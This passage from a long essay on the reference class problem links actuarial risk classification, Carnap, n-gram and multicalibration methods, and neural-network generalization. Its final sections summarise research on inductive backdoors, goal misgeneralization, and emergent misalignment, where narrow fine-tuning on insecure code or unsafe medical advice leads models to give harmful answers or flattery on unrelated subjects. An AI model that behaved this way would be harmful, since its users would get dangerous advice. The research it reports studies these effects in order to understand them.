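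A draft revision of the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, published for comment in January 2024 and still listed by the board as a draft in June 2026, would require a rational explanation that the link between a characteristic and a risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". This is a useful answer to the worry about arbitrariness because it requires a reason that another actuary can assess, but not proof that no other class would be suitable. Two actuaries could both meet this requirement and still quote Smith different premiums.

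The law can forbid insurers to use a class even when its statistics are good. A 2004 EU directive required equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* case summary describes an exemption that let member states allow different premiums for men and women if sex was a determining factor according to "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data". The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that relied on it. On 1 March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011) declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

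The exemption had covered only differences supported by accurate figures, so the ruling did not find that the insurers had miscalculated. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the court, objected to using sex as "a kind of substitute criterion for other distinguishing features", in a passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes. Her examples included people's use of stimulants and the sports they play. Insurers used sex partly because it is easier to record than people's habits.

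When an insurer stops using a class to set premiums, the difference in costs remains. Suppose a type of cover costs an insurer £120 a year for each man and £60 for each woman. With equal numbers of each, a single premium of £90 breaks even. If a third of the women then decide the cover isn't worth £90, the average cost rises to £96. This is the change in the mix of customers that worried Venn. Standard No. 12 suggests that an insurer can watch for it by charging both sexes the same premium but testing its finances with separate figures for men and women, so the class used to set the price can differ from the class used to check it.

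### The same formula in Carnap and in word counts

Carnap's inductive logic uses almost the same formula as Bühlmann's. Suppose we have examined *s* individuals, each of which falls into one of *k* categories, and found *s*ⱼ of them in category *j*. Carnap's probability that the next individual also falls into category *j* is

(*s*ⱼ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

This equals *Z* times the observed frequency *s*ⱼ/*s* plus (1 − *Z*) times 1/*k*, with *Z* = *s*/(*s* + λ). Lambda therefore plays the same role as *K*. If it is zero, we rely entirely on the observed frequency, and if it is very large, we nearly ignore that frequency. The complement, 1/*k*, gives each category an equal share, so it depends on the choice of categories and not on a broader group's record. With six disasters in ten articles, two categories and a lambda of 40, the probability of a disaster is 26/50, or 0.52. An actuary who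 uses a *K* of 40 and a complement of 0.1 gets 0.20.

Statisticians have a version that allows an unequal starting point. In the beta-binomial model in Open Actuarial Textbooks, the estimate after *x* successes in *m* trials is (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *m*), where *a* and *b* describe the prior belief. Setting *a* to 4 and *b* to 36 gives a prior rate of 0.1 the weight of 40 cases. Six disasters in ten articles then give an estimate of 10/50, or 0.20, the same as the actuary's.

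Carnap also calculated the lambda that would give the smallest average squared error if we already knew the true frequencies. With two categories, it is 24 if 60% of individuals fall into one of them, and about 0.56 if 90% do. The more lopsided the split, the sooner we should trust the record. But if we knew the true frequencies, we would not need an estimate, so lambda remains a guess about how uniform the world is, just as *K* is a guess about how much groups differ.

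Early language models had the same problem. Before neural networks, the standard method was to count which words had followed the last few words of the prompt. A longer context was more informative but appeared less often in the data. Slava Katz of IBM proposed a widely used remedy, called backing off, in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component of a Speech Recognizer* (1987). If a word had followed the long context in the data, Katz's model used its frequency there, slightly reduced. The model divided the leftover probability among words that had not followed that context, according to how often they followed a shorter one.

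MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A Hierarchical Dirichlet Language Model*, blended the two contexts instead. In their model, the probability of a word is a weighted average of its frequency after the preceding word and a general rate for that word. The frequency has weight *n*/(*n* + α), where *n* is the number of times the preceding word occurred, and the general rate has the remaining weight. This is Bühlmann's formula with α in place of *K*. They estimated α from the training text, so their portfolio was all the contexts in that text.

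They also noticed that the obvious complement, a word's overall frequency, can be what an actuary would call biased. If a writer keeps saying "you see", the word "see" is about as common as "you", but it nearly always comes straight after "you". After an unfamiliar word, "see" is therefore much less likely than its overall frequency suggests. A better general rate depends on how many different contexts a word appears in.

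In 2024, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues revived the method on a modern scale with *Infini-gram*, which can look up contexts of any length in a collection of five trillion tokens. Their model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs at least once in the collection and predicts from what followed it there. This amounts to applying Reichenbach's rule and treating even a single case as reliable. The model's top guess matched the next token of human-written text 47% of the time, an impressive rate for a method based on counting.

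For the 2035 article, however, backing off would make the reference class depend on where the date appears. These models shorten a context by dropping its earliest words, and a newspaper article usually has its date at the top, so the model would drop the date early and treat the article as ordinary news. If the user had typed the date at the end of the prompt, the model would have kept it and dropped the headline. The rule is sensible on average because nearby words usually matter more than distant ones in ordinary text, but that is no reason to think a date matters less at the top of a page. Neural models don't discard words in a fixed order, so they need not make this choice.

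### Risks with no claims record

An insurer that offers a new kind of cover may have no claims record. Feldblum imagines a policy that pays $1,000 at most once per period, with no past claims and nothing similar to compare it to. A regulator sets the expected cost by picking a random number between $0 and $1,000, and gets $670. After five years, the few claims so far suggest $245. If the aim is accuracy, the insurer should now use $245, because the $670 was not based on evidence. If the aim is to avoid sudden changes and the record is given a weight of 40%, the new figure is 0.4 × $245 + 0.6 × $670 = $500. Although the first price was arbitrary, either method moves it towards the real cost as claims arrive.

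Insurance against mistakes by AI systems is a recent example. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. According to a *Financial Times* report that May, Armilla assesses a customer's AI model before insuring it and pays for losses if the model later performs worse than expected. A policy might pay out if a chatbot gave correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% of the time later.

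Armilla makes up for the missing claims record by testing, and it insures against performance falling below the tested level. Someone still has to choose the test questions, and a chatbot could score 95% on those and much less on the questions its users ask. But the contract gives both sides a standard they can check, and lawsuits and refunds will eventually show whether the premiums were too low.

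Other insurers have tried to avoid pricing AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their ordinary policies. A language model can't decline to predict. It can output "I don't know what will happen in 2035", but to produce even that sentence it has to assign a probability to every possible next token at each step.

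### Checks on an insurer and on a prediction

An insurer can tolerate a partly arbitrary reference class because later events, most importantly claims, limit the damage. Bühlmann justifies credibility on the grounds that every group of customers with the same record should pay for its own claims, an idea he credits to a letter from the actuary Paul Thyrion. This requires calibration, which the insurer can check by comparing each group's premiums with its claims. Under Standard No. 12, actuaries should likewise review their classes against "emerging experience".

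Smith's death will eventually be recorded and count as evidence against a bad classification, but the user's half-written article dated 2035 will never have a real outcome to check its classification against. Scoring a model on real newspapers from that year would test how well it predicts newspapers, but wouldn't show that the prompt belonged in the same reference class.

Insurers also lose business if they use bad classes, because one that overcharges young customers loses them to a rival with better classes. The nineteenth-century assessment societies charged for life insurance without regard to age, and they failed. Millions of language model users change supplier too, but they leave because an answer was dull, wrong or unhelpful. They cannot tell whether the model gave a disaster a probability of 0.6 or 0.1. Competition therefore affects what an assistant writes much more than it affects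 which texts the model's probabilities match.

Regulation can determine which reference class to use. After the Test-Achats ruling, a European insurer no longer had to decide whether Smith's sex belonged in his premium. A regulator or developer could similarly declare that a model should treat every article with a newspaper's headline and date as news. People could criticise that rule as unfair or useless, but not for getting the prompt's own frequencies wrong.

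A developer can apply the three practical criteria of Boor's six to a prompt with no real continuation. The data on newspaper articles and future-dated texts are available, the calculations are easy, and there is a sensible explanation for using either. A developer can also check how far two groups of texts overlap, which gives some idea of whether their errors are independent. Actuaries judge the remaining two criteria, accuracy and freedom from bias, by next year's costs, which Boor says would be the best statistic of all. An actuary can observe those costs after a year, but a developer will never have a real continuation of this prompt to check an estimate against.

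## Testing predictions against many reference classes at once

An actuary setting a premium relies on one reference class or blends a few, but a computer can test a model's predictions against thousands of overlapping classes and correct the model wherever it fails. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert argue that such tests remove most of the arbitrariness when someone makes many predictions and can collect data on the outcomes. They argue that two people who agree on the data can't both keep well-supported models that often disagree. They do not claim to find John Smith's one true chance of reaching 61.

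### Consistency with a class

A model is consistent with a class if its average prediction for the members is within a chosen error ε of the share of them for whom the event happens. Suppose a model's predicted probabilities of reaching age 61 average 0.27 for 1,000 consumptives, and 250 of them reach it. The model is consistent with that class if ε is 0.05, but not if ε is 0.01. The test uses only the average, so the result would be the same whether the model gave everyone 0.27 or gave half of them 0.54 and the rest zero.

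Multicalibration is consistency with every class in a large collection at once. The classes can overlap, so Smith can count as an Englishman in one test and as a consumptive in another, and nobody has to choose between them. A class can also depend on the model's own output, such as everyone to whom it gives a probability of 0.2. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 to protect small groups from inaccurate predictions. They proved that a multicalibrated model always exists and showed how to build one by repeatedly finding a class on which the model fails and shifting its predictions there by the size of the error. The amount of data this method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, which only doubles between a thousand classes and a million. The method also needs more data as the rarest class gets rarer.

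Good overall accuracy does not make these tests unnecessary. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated a population with four demographic groups and compared a flexible random forest with a simple linear model. The random forest was often more accurate overall but could still have larger average errors within groups than the linear model.

### Two models that pass every test

More than one model can pass the same tests, even when there are many. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young men, old men, young women and old women, and an event happens to half of the men, half of the women, half of the young and half of the old.

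| Group | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Old men | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Young women | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Old women | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both models' predictions average 0.5 for men, women, the young and the old, so both are consistent with all four classes, even though their predictions differ by 0.8 for every person.

Medical risk scores can disagree in this way. In *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) describe an earlier comparison of three coronary heart disease risk scores. Guidelines recommend aspirin for patients at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Chang and colleagues treat this as another form of the reference class problem, because each score implicitly groups a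 patient with different people.

We can use the models' disagreement to choose the next test. In the toy population, Model A gives young men and old women a higher probability than Model B does, so we make those two groups into a new class and collect their outcomes. Model A's average prediction for this class is 0.9 and Model B's is 0.1, so no outcome rate could match both. If the event happens to 60% of the class, Model A's average is 0.3 too high and Model B's is 0.5 too low.

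Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn this into a procedure that corrects the models as well as refuting them. Suppose two models disagree about a region containing 10% of all cases, and the first model always predicts a lower probability there than the second. The first model's predictions average 0.3 in the region, the second's average 0.5, and the event happens in 48% of the cases. The first model's average is 0.18 too low, so we add 0.18 to each of its predictions in the region.

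This lowers the model's mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Adding *d* to every prediction in the region changes the average squared error there by *d*² − 2*d* × 0.18. With *d* = 0.18, the change is −0.0324. The region holds a tenth of all cases, so the error over the whole population falls by 0.00324.

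The averages in the region are now 0.48 and 0.50, but the two models may still differ on particular cases within it. If so, those cases form another region, and the procedure continues. It stops when the models differ by more than a chosen gap ε on less than a chosen share α of cases.

Roth and colleagues prove that it must stop. As long as the models differ by more than ε on at least a share α of the cases, we can split those cases by which model's prediction is higher, so that the differences don't cancel out. One of the two parts holds at least α/2 of all cases. The models' averages there differ by at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more away from the observed rate. Correcting that model lowers its mean squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. The procedure also rounds each correction, which helps to prevent overfitting but can cost up to half of the improvement,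 leaving at least αε²/16. A squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most

(*B*₁ + *B*₂) × 16/(αε²),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the models' mean squared errors at the start. If both are 0.2, and we want the models to differ by more than 0.1 on less than 10% of cases, the limit is 6,400 rounds. This is a worst case. The round in the example reduced the error by about 50 times the guaranteed minimum.

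The outcomes must come from fresh data that neither model has trained on. The amount needed grows roughly with 1/(α³ε²), so halving both α and ε takes about 32 times as much data. This amount does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much they record about each person. That is a strong answer to the worry that narrower descriptions always leave too few records, because the procedure estimates rates only for large regions where two models disagree, not for people exactly like Smith.

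Researchers had often found equally accurate models that disagree, but they were usually comparing models of one type, such as decision trees of limited depth. A corrected model is the original plus a list of adjustments, and it doesn't have to belong to that type. With limited data, however, these adjustments can slightly raise the overall error, as Ye and Li found when calibrating within many small cells.

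Comparing two models is essential. Roth and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests of a single forecaster. If such a test is certain to pass someone who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing about them can also pass it, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts strategically. Tests that compare two forecasters can distinguish the informed one from the uninformed one.

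### What remains open about one person

Roth and colleagues promise that predictions will agree, but not that they will be true. They imagine one world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God picked half of the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Records of rain would look the same in both worlds. A model that predicts 0.5 every day is exactly right in the first world and always wrong in the second, but it passes every test we could run in either.

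The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1985 that, with unlimited data, two forecasters' predictions must eventually agree if both forecasters are calibrated on every selection of cases that a computer program could make. Their predictions can still differ substantially on any finite set of cases.

Kasey, an imaginary person, is in the 1% of the population about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help Kasey. Roth and colleagues reply that few people are in this position, so an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. This is a sensible policy for a hospital or a parole board, but it doesn't determine Kasey's probability.

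Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises a related objection to writers on fairness, who often argue that if a risk score is calibrated within each racial group, a given score means the same thing for everyone, whatever their race. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but in only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Although the algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, Emily's own risk is still unclear.

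Further tests would partly fix this. The algorithm fails the test for women, and correcting it lowers Emily's figure to 0.675. Correcting it again after a test on 20-year-old white women raises her figure to 0.70. But Emily has other attributes, and the tests have to stop when the groups become too small to measure. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor we can form a group of exactly the people it got wrong. Nobody can identify that group in advance, and multicalibration uses only classes that we can identify with limited data and computing power.

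Hu briefly discusses the reconciliation procedure and accepts that multicalibration may make individual predictions more accurate. But Hu says a score still won't mean the same thing for different people unless someone has first solved the reference class problem for each of them. That seems right, but Roth and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

Roth and Tolbert reject a more optimistic view, which the philosopher Oliver Buchholz defended in 2023. Buchholz argued that deep neural networks, which include language models, can sometimes overcome the reference class problem. A network that classifies photographs uses thousands of details of each one, as if it were placing the photograph in a very narrow reference class, yet it still classifies new photographs accurately. Buchholz suggests this is because training favours simple solutions, which give irrelevant details little weight.

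Roth and Tolbert reply in a footnote that equally accurate networks often disagree about particular cases. For example, two networks could each classify 95% of photographs correctly but make their mistakes on different ones. This is a good reply if solving the problem means finding the one right reference class for each case, but Buchholz claims only that a network can make a well-justified choice that leads to accurate predictions in some settings. Buchholz's evidence comes from settings in which the new cases resemble the training data and have a known right answer, so it gives little guidance on the 2035 newspaper article.

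### Disagreements without outcomes

The reconciliation procedure needs outcomes from the region where the models disagree. Suppose two language models both match the 60% rate of disasters among future-dated texts and the 10% rate among newspaper articles. For newspaper articles dated 2035, one model gives a disaster a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.9. If the data contain no such articles, this disagreement has zero weight, like the disagreement about the reactor prompt. The procedure then stops before its first round because, by its standard, the two models already agree almost everywhere.

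A class that is merely rare causes a similar difficulty. Roth and colleagues show that after reconciliation, the two models' averages over a class with share μ of all cases differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α and ε both at 0.01, the limit is 0.03 for a class that holds half of the cases and 1.01 for a class that holds 1% of them. The second limit is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

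They also propose "contestable" models, which come with a reserved set of data. Anyone can challenge such a model by naming a group on which its average prediction is wrong. If the error is large enough on the reserved data, the model changes. A challenge fails if the group is too small, so even a well-argued challenge to the predictions for newspaper articles dated 2035 would fail.

A kind of case that is rare in the data may be common in use. Roth and colleagues note that their guarantee covers 99% of the distribution from which the data come. If that distribution doesn't represent the population, the remaining 1% could stand for many people. This is a serious problem for a language model, since a kind of prompt that hardly appears on the web, such as an instruction to a software agent, might make up much of what its users type. Kasey's remedy of giving special attention to a few difficult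 cases could then take too much work.

A developer can sometimes find out which of two models is wrong by collecting more text. When their predictions differ on code for a new product, the developer can wait for programmers to write some and check how it actually continues. This doesn't work for the user's unfinished newspaper article, because it has no real continuation to collect.

### Guarantees for other populations

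Some guarantees extend to populations for which there is no outcome data. Statisticians often have to use a survey of one population to estimate an average for another. They usually reweight the survey, counting a respondent more heavily if people like them are more common in the target population than in the surveyed one. This requires data on the makeup of the target population, and new weights for every target.

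In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed that multicalibration can replace the separate reweightings. Suppose a collection of texts is 80% newspaper articles and 20% stories, and that 10% of the articles and 60% of the stories turn to a disaster. The overall rate is 20%, so a model that gives every text a probability of 0.2 is right on average, but it would be badly wrong on a collection with 20% articles and 80% stories, where the rate is 50%. A model that is consistent with both classes averages 0.1 on articles and 0.6 on stories. Its average over the new collection is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.5, and it can be built without knowing the new mix.

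In general, the collection of tests has to include the reweighting that turns the source population into the target. Here, this reweighting counts each article a quarter as much and each story four times as much. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that a model multicalibrated for a collection of reweightings estimates the target's average about as well as the best reweighting in that collection would. It also extends the approach from averages to prediction and measures of uncertainty. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies the approach to estimates of how much different patients benefit from a treatment.

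These results assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of cases can change but the frequency of outcomes for each kind of case stays the same. The plumber's "Dear John" letters break this assumption because that opening usually leads to something else on the web. Newspapers would also break it if they wrote about disasters more often in 2035 than before, and reweighting old articles couldn't reveal that change.

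The target must also resemble some reweighting in the collection. Ye and Li give a bound for imperfect matches, which weakens as the true reweighting gets further from the nearest one in the collection. Even with a perfect match, reweighting can magnify errors. If the target consists entirely of a group that makes up 1% of the source, an error of 0.001 in the source-wide test allows an error of 0.1 within the group, because the test averages over everyone and counts people outside the group as zero.

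Reweighting multiplies the weight each case already has in the source, so a case with zero weight stays at zero. These guarantees can therefore cover a population in which future-dated stories are fifty times as common as in the training data, but not one that includes a kind of prompt the source never produces.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method that learns from the training data alone can guarantee better predictions on prompts outside that data than always answering 0.5. Two worlds could have identical training data, yet every newspaper article dated 2035 turns to a disaster in the first world and none does in the second. Any method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must give a disaster the same probability *q* in both. Its squared error is (1 − *q*)² in the first world and *q*² in the second, and at least one of these is 0.25 or more. Ignoring the data and always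 answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 in both. Under log loss, the penalty is likewise at least 0.69 in one of the worlds.

If the source contains such articles but they make up only one text in a million, a sample of 100,000 texts has about a 90% chance of including none. The two worlds then usually produce the same sample, so the learner is in nearly the same position.

To do better, a method has to assume something that links the new prompts to the old ones. Covariate shift alone isn't enough, because it concerns kinds of case that occur in both populations. The training data can't rule out either of two further assumptions. If newspapers have the same rate of disasters whatever the date, the best prediction for the 2035 article is 0.1. If future-dated texts have the same rate whatever the format, the best prediction is 0.6.

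## How trained models respond to unfamiliar inputs

A trained model still gives some probability that the newspaper article dated 2035 will go on to describe a disaster. If that probability is close to 0.1, the model is in effect treating the article as news, and if it is close to 0.6, as a future-dated text. We can find out which by running the model, but that doesn't tell us whether the model ought to treat the article that way.

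A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one prediction over another when both fit the training data equally well. To see where such a bias can come from, suppose a small program predicts whether a text turns to a disaster from two clues, a future date and a storytelling style. Its prediction is

*a* × date + *b* × style,

where each clue counts as 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. In the training data, the clues always occur together. Every text with both clues turns to a disaster, and no text with neither does, so the program fits the data perfectly whenever *a* + *b* = 1. The 2035 article has the date without the style. Its prediction is therefore *a*, which the data leave open.

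Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number in small steps, in proportion to how strongly that number affects the error. Here *a* and *b* affect the error equally, so every step changes both by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its starting value.

| Version of the program | Final *a* | Final *b* | Prediction for the 2035 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers start at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
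| *a* starts at 0.6 and *b* at 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both start at 0, but the style clue counts as 2 instead of 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All three versions have zero error on the training data. The first two differ only in their starting values, which a random seed sets in a real network. The third differs in how the program represents its input, which is a design choice. Many developers use weight decay, which penalizes large internal numbers and would slowly pull the second version towards the first. Nobody can do these calculations for a network with billions of numbers, so researchers train many networks and compare them.

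### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned to fill in missing words. Researchers adapt such a model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small classifier added on top.

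McCoy and colleagues tested 100 trained copies of a model on whether one sentence follows from another. On new sentence pairs from the same source as the training pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. The study then used pairs on which grammar gives a different answer from a cruder rule, that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one. The crude rule works on many ordinary pairs, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst copies applied the crude rule every time, and even the best didn't follow grammar reliably.

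The copies gave reasonably consistent results in five of the six main categories of test pair, so the seed mattered a great deal in only one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies using grammar and those matching words lay in separate regions of low loss. This suggests two distinct solutions rather than a smooth range between them.

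D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. This is the practical side of the non-identifiability argument.

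A random seed usually sets several things at once. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), which fine-tuned image models to tell whether two shapes were the same, it set only the order and grouping of the training images. For the two models that generalized best, most of the five runs did well on three new sets of shapes, but one or two runs did much worse on all three.

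A handful of runs can miss a rare outcome. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a maze, changing only the seed. "Go to white things" and "go to lines" both fit that training. When a maze contained a white gem and a yellow line, only one agent was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose the gem. Training just ten agents would have given about a 2% chance of finding one like it.

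### Counting brackets or nesting them

The crude rule for BERT fits its training data only roughly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit exactly. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. For each of the million training strings, either both rules accepted it, as with "(())", or both rejected it. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but weren't properly nested.

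Every model was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the kind seen in training. One cluster of models accepted nearly all the test strings, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while two- and three-layer models could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings.

Weight decay made counting more common among models with one or three layers, but made nesting more common among two-layer models. Buchholz's defence of neural networks relied on the claim that training favours simple solutions. That may be true, but the number of layers here seems to affect which solution is simplest.

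A small third cluster of models classified the test strings by their first bracket alone, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule is right for only three-quarters of the training strings, so the models must have used a better rule on familiar strings and dropped it on unfamiliar ones. This resembles Kripke's invented function "quus", which departs from addition only for large numbers. All the models in this cluster had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that a crude rule from early in training survived because later training suppressed it only on the training strings.

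The rule can also change during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examines models that learn a grammatical task with two possible rules, one based on word order and the other on sentence structure. Some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two even though their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady. In the runs that kept switching, the rule the model ends up with depends on when training stops.

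Li and colleagues could often predict a model's rule from its attention heads, without showing it any test strings. Attention heads are the components that select which earlier tokens a Transformer draws on. If a head distinguished places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other places, the model usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers replaced the attention with an even spread over all earlier tokens, models with the more common type of head followed the nesting rule more closely, so the pattern predicted the rule without producing it.

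### From old bird names to a whole century

Large language models can generalize in more surprising ways, because they have already learned from many kinds of text before fine-tuning starts. In "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. These data fit both a narrow class, answers about birds that use old names, and a very broad one, answers written in the nineteenth century. The model generalized to the broad class and took on a nineteenth-century persona even when the subject wasn't birds.

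Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for similar cases. Their software produced datasets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters (its internal numbers) on each, and kept the datasets that increased one of eight chosen behaviours, which included answering as if from the nineteenth century. The final collection has 6,575 datasets.

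Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five other models on these datasets, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Across all eight behaviours, 72% of the datasets had a detectable effect in all five models, and for the nineteenth-century behaviour the figure was 85%. This is good evidence that the effects come largely from the data rather than from one model's quirks. However, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning, as Betley and colleagues had also found. The least predictable effects transferred least well. Those that three AI auditors all failed to identify carried over to all five models only 53% of the time.

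A model can also adopt an era's writing style without adopting its beliefs. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports on fine-tuning with astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In one experiment, the model's writing became more speculative and hedged, but geocentric continuations fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. In another, premodern styles of explanation rose from about 31% to 65%, while geocentric continuations rose only from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. The class "text from that century" therefore has parts, such as style and belief, that a model can adopt to different degrees.

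Without fine-tuning on period text, most models lean towards modern text even when the task is historical. *Chronologic* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers to historical questions. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing, because they could give modern wording a higher probability than the authentic answer. Fine-tuning on period text helped one of the weaker models considerably.

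### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The code fits at least two reference classes, the work of a bad programmer and the output of an assistant that harms its users.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of misalignment follows a gradient. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, answers to the closer prompts tended to be more harmful. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure uses the best layer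 in each model, so it somewhat overstates the relationship, but the pattern held across many layers.

This looks more like weighting past cases by their resemblance to the new one than choosing a single class. What counts as resemblance depends on what the model learned earlier, and it includes format as well as subject. Presenting the same material as code instead of advice made the effect about half as large on average.

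How far a trained behaviour spreads to other subjects is also fairly regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, among other things, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice about medicine and other subjects, such as home repairs. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. When the rates for one subject were plotted against those for another on this scale, the points lay close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted all five models. For example, if the slope were 0.5, a rise from 50% to 84% on medicine could go with a rise from 16% to 31% on home repairs.

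Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along its line. Updating only the last three layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice, so the model could learn the medical lesson with less spread to other subjects. For a model left out of the calculation, the line predicted flattery much better than unsafe advice, with median scores of 0.94 and 0.67, where 1 is a perfect prediction. One model's slope from extreme sports to medicine was only 0.16, while the other four ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

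Results on model size are harder to reconcile. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds consistent emergent misalignment in models with more than 200 billion parameters but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread regularly in models with at most 14 billion. Part of the explanation may be that they studied spread from one kind of advice to another, which is a short distance by Li, Dai and colleagues' measure.

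Other work gives reasons to distrust single results. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) looked for traits that grow stronger over successive rounds of fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated two of the cases they found, changing only the later random seeds, one trait grew stronger again in none of ten runs and the other in five of ten.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, which frontier models rarely do. The paper suggests that many of these fine-tuned models are broken. That may be right, but we should also expect contradictions from a predictor that divides its probability between two kinds of author. A model that gives a disaster a probability of 0.35 will write some articles with one and some without, so its articles need not all reflect a single reference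 class.

### Instructions and labels in training

If the model's choice depends on what the training texts have in common, changing the context around those texts should change what the model carries over to new inputs. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers in capitalised Spanish. In some runs, they put an instruction before every training example, then tested the model on unrelated questions without the instruction.

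| Instruction during training | Spanish in the test | Capitals in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| To speak Spanish | Almost never | Often |
| To use capitals | Yes | Almost never |

The training answers were the same in all three rows. With the first instruction, the Spanish fits a narrow class (answers to someone who wants Spanish), while the capitals still look like a general habit. Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making a trait less surprising. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss on that word is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training has much less to correct when the instruction is present.

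A further experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association suppressed the trait only after the model had learned it. The main result also held on Qwen, and more cleanly than on GPT-4.1, where the instruction to speak Spanish had also weakened the learning of capitals.

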